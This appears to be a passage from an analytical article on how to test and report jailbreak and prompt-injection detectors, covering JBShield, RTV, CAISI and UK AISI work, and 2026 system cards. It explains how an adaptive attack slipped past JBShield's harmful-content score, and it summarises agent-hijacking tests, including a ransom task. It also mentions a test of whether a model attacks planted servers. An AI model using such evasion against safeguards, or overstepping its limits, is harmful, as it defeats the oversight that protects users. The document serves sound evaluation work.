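The choice of cases could matter a lot. An adaptive ASR of 50% on 40 cases means 20 successes. If those cases are among the 420, the ASR over the whole set could be anywhere from 4.8% (20/420), if the attacks failed on every other case, to 95.2%, if they succeeded on all of them. By the same reasoning, the average of 41.8% guarantees only about 4% over the whole set, which is below the static average of 21.7%. The study does show that adaptive attacks can beat defences with low static rates, but measuring the gap between static and adaptive rates would require the static ASR on the same 40 cases.

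He and colleagues also present their own defence, RETA, which trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's task. The six adaptive attacks averaged an ASR of 2.92% against it on one model and 3.75% on the other. If each attack faced 40 cases, these averages mean 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. An attacker who could try all six methods might therefore have succeeded in as many as 7 of the 40 cases on the first model and 9 on the second, or up to about 22%. MEAD's every-attack rule is designed to measure this kind of total.

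### JBShield under an adaptive attack

JBShield involves both the defender's knowledge of the attack and the attacker's knowledge of the defence. Its two scores depend on h(p), the language model's internal state at the end of a prompt p. For the harmful-content score, the developers compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, pick the layer where the two groups differ most, and find the main direction v₁ of the difference. For the jailbreak score, they compare jailbreaks from one attack family with harmful prompts, and again pick a layer and a direction v₂. The scores are:

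harmful-content score = cos(h(p) − average harmless state, v₁)

jailbreak score = cos(h(p) − average harmful state, v₂)

A cosine of 1 means the prompt differs from the average in exactly the expected direction, and 0 means the two directions are at right angles. The second layer and direction differ for each attack family, so the method implicitly assumes that the defender knows the family when a prompt arrives, as Derya and Sunar pointed out in May 2026.

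JBShield's developers had run an adaptive test and reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. Derya and Sunar could not reproduce the test because the developers had not described the attack in enough detail or released its code. Derya and Sunar instead built their own variant of GCG, using full knowledge of the detector, and tested it on one model, Llama-3-8B. They gave JBShield its settings for the GCG family, so the defender knew the attack family in advance.

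An early version of the attack that ignored the detector had an ASR of at most 6.1%. The final version averaged 46.2% over five settings and reached 53.4% in the best one. JBShield's second component, which steers the model towards refusing when it detects a jailbreak, lowered the ASR in that setting to 30.7%.

Derya and Sunar's 53.4% is 47 successes out of 88. They started from 100 harmful requests, but the attack produced a finished prompt for only 88 of them, and they counted only those. An intermediate version of the attack had a reported ASR of 50.0%, which is also 47 successes, but out of 94 finished prompts. Measured against all 100 requests, the final version did no better than the intermediate one, at 47%.

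JBShield flags a prompt only if its jailbreak score and its harmful-content score both reach their thresholds. In the best setting, the jailbreak score did so for all 88 prompts and the harmful-content score for none. The jailbreak part of the detector, which was tuned on examples of GCG, still recognised the adapted attack. JBShield failed because of the harmful-content part, which its developers had tuned only on harmful and harmless prompts. Checking where attack examples were used in building the detector would not have revealed this weakness, and neither would holding out an attack family.

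Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt didn't help either. Derya and Sunar reran the attack against each version.

| Examples of each kind | Reported ASR | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.0% | 52 |
| 20 | 43.6% | 38 |
| 30 | 53.4% | 47 |
| 40 | 64.1% | 59 |
| 50 | 53.9% | 48 |

The jailbreak examples used to calibrate JBShield apparently came from ordinary GCG. Derya and Sunar don't report recalibrating it on prompts from the adapted attack, as a defender would after noticing it. The table therefore shows that adding more of the same kind of example wouldn't fix the problem, but leaves open whether recalibrating on the adapted attack would.

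### RTV, the proposed replacement

Derya and Sunar went on to design RTV, which needs no jailbreaks for calibration. It measures how closely the model's internal state lines up with a direction associated with refusing, at three layers and at the last five word-pieces of the prompt. This gives 15 numbers. RTV then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to two groups of calibration prompts:

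score = the smaller of (distance to the harmless group, distance to the openly harmful group)

RTV flags prompts that resemble neither group. It lets most openly harmful prompts through, on the assumption that the model will refuse them.

With its threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, RTV flagged all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. At 1%, it flagged 133 (81%). The prompts were adapted to JBShield, not RTV, so this was a static test of RTV. The attack also wasn't wholly unfamiliar, because Derya and Sunar had studied how its prompts behave at different layers before choosing RTV's layers. That choice probably made little difference here, since a single layer caught 97.6% of the prompts. Derya and Sunar describe the 164 as all the prompts from the different settings, but the five settings they report produced 463, and they don't explain the difference.

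Another comparison tested JBShield and RTV on nine published attacks, with 50 prompts from each. JBShield had examples of every attack family, while RTV used the same settings throughout.

| Attack family | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| IJP | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| SAA | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| DrAttack | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzler | 99% | 100% |
| Zulu | 99% | 100% |
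| Base64 | 97% | 100% |

Dropping the assumption that the attack family is known lowers the average only slightly, from 95% to 90%, but almost all of the loss is on AutoDAN, PAIR and GCG.

Derya and Sunar tested RTV against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, including its threshold. They tried two attacks on 100 prompts each, and the more effective one succeeded on 7% of them. It needed an average of 514.5 rounds of optimisation out of a permitted 600, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

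They argue that more effort wouldn't help an attacker much, because the attacker has to pursue two conflicting aims and the successful attacks needed only 181 rounds on average. That average is weak evidence, since an attack that needed more than 600 rounds could not have counted as a success. They also tuned the attack on only 20 prompts, and the best setting was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. They ran no check of the attack's strength like the one by Zimmermann and colleagues. Until other researchers have attacked RTV, its 7% deserves about as much confidence as JBShield's 0% did before May 2026.

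### Objections and replies

An adaptive test has no natural end, because the next attack, or a method invented later, may break even a defence that has withstood many others. Nasr and colleagues hold that an evaluation can show only that serious attempts to break a defence failed, and can never prove it secure. A developer can still set a budget in advance and report the budget, the attacks tried and the results, and a later break wouldn't make that report wrong. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, which gives some guidance on when to stop making attempts of the same kind.

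The result also depends on the tester's skill. Derya and Sunar's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.1% to 53.4% as they improved the attack, and a less persistent team might have published the first figure. Developers also have a reason to stop early. These problems mainly cast doubt on low rates, because incompetence can't produce a high ASR, provided that the successes are real. Checks with planted weaknesses help to expose a poor attack. Nasr and colleagues also advise developers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and to release it in a form that others can easily attack.

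Adaptive tests are hard to repeat and compare. Each defence calls for a different attack, people can't repeat a competition under the same conditions, and the automated search varied a great deal from run to run. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defences by their results. But other researchers can check a successful attack without repeating the search that found it. Tramèr and colleagues released their code and offered their altered inputs to the developers of all thirteen defences, and twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. A static test that runs the same attacks on every detector is still better for ranking them, though the ranking doesn't measure security.

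A tester may also assume more access than real attackers have. The attack on JBShield requires reading the model's internal state, which users of a commercial chatbot can't do. Kerckhoffs' principle justifies assuming that the attacker knows the design, but not that they have the model's parameters. But attackers with less access have succeeded too. The adaptive attacks used by He and colleagues relied only on the agent's behaviour, and the competition entrants didn't know what defences they faced.

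These tests may have favoured the attacker. In their tests of four detectors, Nasr and colleagues gave the search each detector's confidence score, which a real service could hide. A service could also suspend an account after a few dozen flagged prompts, long before the search reached 800 attempts. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for stopping some unsophisticated attacks.

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which question a test is meant to answer.

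| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Known attack | Can the detector recognise more of an attack that the defender already has examples of? |
| Held-out family | Can it recognise a new method whose inventor paid no attention to it? |
| Adaptive attacker who sees only outputs | Can a persistent outsider get past it within a given number of attempts? |
| Adaptive attacker with full knowledge | Does it have a weakness that a skilled tester can find within a given budget? |

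Other tests are still needed alongside an adaptive test, even though the adaptive attacker is the best informed. RTV let through only 7% of attempts by an attacker with full knowledge, but it missed 42% of ordinary PAIR prompts. The 42% is not an attack success rate, because some of the missed prompts may not have produced harmful answers. Still, an attacker who used PAIR and knew nothing about RTV might have done better than the one in the adaptive test.

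## Wording the claim so that it matches the test

RTV looks better or worse depending on which test results a reader sees. Readers can interpret a figure only if the claim includes the kind of test that produced it.

### One detector, three results

Suppose a company builds a jailbreak detector using examples from five attack families. The company sets the threshold so that the detector flags about 2% of its users' harmless prompts.

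The detector flags 475 of 500 new prompts from the same five families. The company then rebuilds it five times, leaving out a different family each time, and tests each version on 100 prompts from the missing family. The TPRs are 93%, 88%, 76%, 62% and 31%, an average of 70%. Finally, testers who know the design try to get harmful answers to 50 requests, with up to 100 attempts at each. They succeed on 20, an ASR of 40%.

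| Test | A claim the result supports | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | The detector flagged 95% of new prompts from five attack families that the company used to build it, and about 2% of users' harmless prompts. | The detector stops 95% of jailbreaks. |
| Held-out attacks | When the company left one of the five families out of all tuning, the detector flagged between 31% and 93% of that family's prompts. | The detector catches 70% of new jailbreaks. |
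| Adaptive attacker | Testers who knew the design and had 100 attempts per request got harmful answers to 20 of 50 requests. | Even expert attackers fail 60% of the time. |

"Stops 95% of jailbreaks" omits that the company already had examples of every attack family in the test. The 70% is an average over five published families, which aren't a random sample of future jailbreaks, and nobody designed them to evade this detector. The 60% applies only to these testers and this budget. A 101st attempt or a better team might have succeeded on some of the 30 requests where these testers failed.

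Critics can overclaim too, for example by citing an ASR of 40% as proof that the detector is useless. Its usefulness depends on how the testers would have done without it. If they would have succeeded with 45 of the 50 requests, the detector cut the ASR from 90% to 40%.

### What a report should state

The table lists the details readers need, filled in for the invented detector.

| What to state | Example entry |
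|---|---|
| The data behind every setting | Weights: 1,000 jailbreaks from five families and 2,000 harmless prompts. Layer: fixed in advance. Threshold: 5,000 harmless prompts from users |
| FPR on realistic traffic | 105 of another 5,000 harmless prompts from users (2.1%) |
| TPR for each family | Known: 99, 97, 96, 94 and 89 out of 100. Held out: 93, 88, 76, 62 and 31 out of 100 |
| The attacker's access | Knew the design and saw the service's replies, but not the scores or parameters |
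| The attacker's budget | Four testers for two weeks, with up to 100 attempts per request |
| What counted as a success | A harmful answer, confirmed by a person |
| Successes per request and per attempt | 20 of 50 requests (40%), and 20 of 3,900 attempts (0.5%) |
| Cases left out | None |

The false positive rate should be measured on real users' prompts because a threshold set on other harmless text can produce several times as many false alarms as expected. The last row would have helped readers of the adaptive test of JBShield, which counted only the 88 requests for which the attack produced a finished prompt.

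The 40% and the 0.5% come from the same test. The testers stopped working on a request once they had succeeded, so the 30 requests on which they never succeeded account for 3,000 of the 3,900 attempts. Publishing only the 0.5% would make the detector look far stronger than publishing only the 40%.

### Two calculations

Suppose a detector withstands 100 attempts without a single success for the attacker. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then:

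chance of no successes in n attempts = (1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 100 attempts, p is 2.95%. The test therefore can't rule out that about 3 in every 100 attempts would succeed in the long run. If that were the true rate, an attacker would have a 45% chance of at least one success in the next 20 attempts. To bring the limit down to 0.3%, testers would need about 1,000 attempts without a success.

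The other calculation starts from a detector that catches 95% of attempts. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts gets past it at least once with probability:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

A TPR of 95% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of attackers fail, unless each of them tries only once.

### Attempts that aren't independent

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't affect the next. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by using each failure to choose what to try next. Suppose the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after every failure. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is then 96%, compared with 64% for an attacker who learns nothing. The 3% limit also becomes unreliable, because after 100 failures the attacker may have learned enough to make the next attempt much more likely to succeed.

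Repeated attempts can also help an attacker less than the formula predicts. If a detector always gives the same prompt the same score, sending it 100 times tests the detector only once. Some harmful requests are harder to get past a detector than others. A detector might catch 95% of attempts because prompts for 5% of harmful requests always get through and the rest never do. Then 20 attempts at a randomly chosen request would succeed 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

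The formula can be far off. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, reports a test by the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute used prompt injections to try to make an AI agent carry out five harmful or unwanted tasks. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

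Gray Swan, a security company, found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Testers should therefore measure success at several attempt budgets rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

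### How public bodies report and advise

CAISI's post also shows how much the choice of attack matters. Its staff tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted the attacks supplied with AgentDojo better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

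The 11% comes from a static attack and the 81% from an adaptive one. The post's "held-out" tasks were held out from the attackers. The testers developed their attacks on some of the user's tasks in a simulated office and measured success on others, to check that the attacks didn't depend on the details of one task. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which cover travel, banking and workplace chat.

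An accurate claim would be that new attacks developed for this model succeeded in 81% of tests on tasks the attackers hadn't used to develop them. CAISI doesn't give the number of trials, a margin of error or the hours the testers spent, so readers can't judge how much effort an attacker would need to match the result.

CAISI recommends reporting each harmful task separately, because the average of 57% combined very different harms. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete them and send a ransom demand. The ransom task rarely succeeded but would do far more damage. A detector's maker could likewise report which kinds of harm the missed attacks would cause.

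CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks that beat weaker models were less likely to work on robust ones. A new model may therefore do well on a stored set of attacks partly because people wrote them against weaker models.

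UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, advises developers on safeguards against misuse, which include detectors. Its five steps are to state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. In the first step, developers should preferably name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make. This would stop a company from setting out to "prevent misuse" and then testing only against people who copy prompts from the internet.

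The evidence can include attacks by people, automated attacks and tests on existing data sets. UK AISI wants outsiders to gather or review this evidence. But in its summary of the five steps, UK AISI doesn't ask developers whether they used those data sets to build the safeguards. A developer could follow the summary and still present a known-attack result without labelling it as one.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a more informative way to report an attacker's effort. Each tester tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent. The developer then adjusts these curves for safeguards that the testers didn't face, such as account bans. The adjusted curves show what an attacker could achieve in an hour or a week, whereas an attack success rate applies to only one level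 of effort.

### System cards from 2026

A system card is a developer's account of a new model's tests and risks. The examples here come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Both cover prompt injection. Many of the tests measure the model's own resistance to it, but some add detectors. Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, check the material an agent reads and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction.

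| Test | Kind of attack | Result | Left unstated alongside the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 1,130 attacks from the Gray Swan contest | Static | 2.0% ASR within 15 attempts | Whether Anthropic trained the model on attacks from the contest |
| Opus 5, coding | Optimised against earlier models, then used on Opus 5 | Success in 13 of 40 scenarios, or 4 of 40 with probes, at 200 attempts each | The probes' FPR |
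| Opus 5, web browsing with extra safeguards | Written by professional testers | Success in 0 of 129 scenarios, at 10 attempts each | Whether the testers adapted their attacks to these safeguards, and the safeguards' FPR |
| Astra, OpenAI's internal injection test | From an attacker of the kind used in training | 99.79% resisted | The chance of success over repeated attempts |
| Astra, 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan contests | Static | 8.5% ASR within 15 attempts | Whether OpenAI trained the model on attacks from the contests |

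Anthropic presents its coding test as adaptive. The automated attacker had trained on the test's 40 scenarios, an advantage real attackers rarely have. But it trained by attacking earlier models, so the result may understate what an attacker trained against Opus 5 could do.

Only 0.56% of the coding attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no probes. The attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, but would have broken about 27 if every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed. Successes were even more concentrated in a test of agents that control a computer through its screen, where about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Readers can see this concentration because Anthropic gives results both per attempt and per scenario.

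In the browsing test, the extra safeguards were the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. If the 129 scenarios are treated as independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, even with zero observed successes. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower that limit to 0.23%, but this is too optimistic because the ten attempts at each scenario have a lot in common. Both limits also assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks users will face, but Anthropic selected them.

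Anthropic argues that the probes and the classifier fail independently because the probes check what comes in and the classifier checks what the agent does, but checking different points doesn't guarantee independence. If each missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both if the failures were independent, but up to 10% could if the same attacks looked ordinary at both points. Anthropic doesn't report separate miss rates for the two safeguards in this test, which readers would need to check the argument.

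The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* claims more than the evidence supports, even with its "may". It also credits the model for a result that depended on the extra safeguards. Without them, attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. A headline that matched the test would read "No attack succeeded in 129 browsing scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on".

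A low attack success rate in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that, in the February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding test. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

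OpenAI's 99.79% is closest to a known-attack result because the test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI had already used GPT-Red to generate training examples for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6, and continued the approach with Astra. The figure is also an average over single attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts.

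OpenAI describes the attacks in its jailbreak tests more clearly. Half the prompts in its static tests came from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. Readers would need separate scores for the two halves, since a combined 98% could mean 100% on one and 96% on the other. In another test, attackers adapted over several turns of conversation. OpenAI states that it held these attackers out of training and that they differed considerably from the ones it trained on. It counts Astra as successful only if the model withstands every attempt in the budget. The test covers the model without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products.

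In one test of whether Astra respects restrictions, the model never attacked servers that OpenAI had planted as a temptation. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment section. It says this result doesn't show that the model would respect every limit in real use, because the test covered only two planted services during unusually hard hacking exercises.

The two cards' Gray Swan attack success rates, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra, are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards, with a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. OpenAI's set includes later attacks, and the safeguards may have differed too. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without extra safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Claiming that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra would require testing both on the same attacks under the same conditions.
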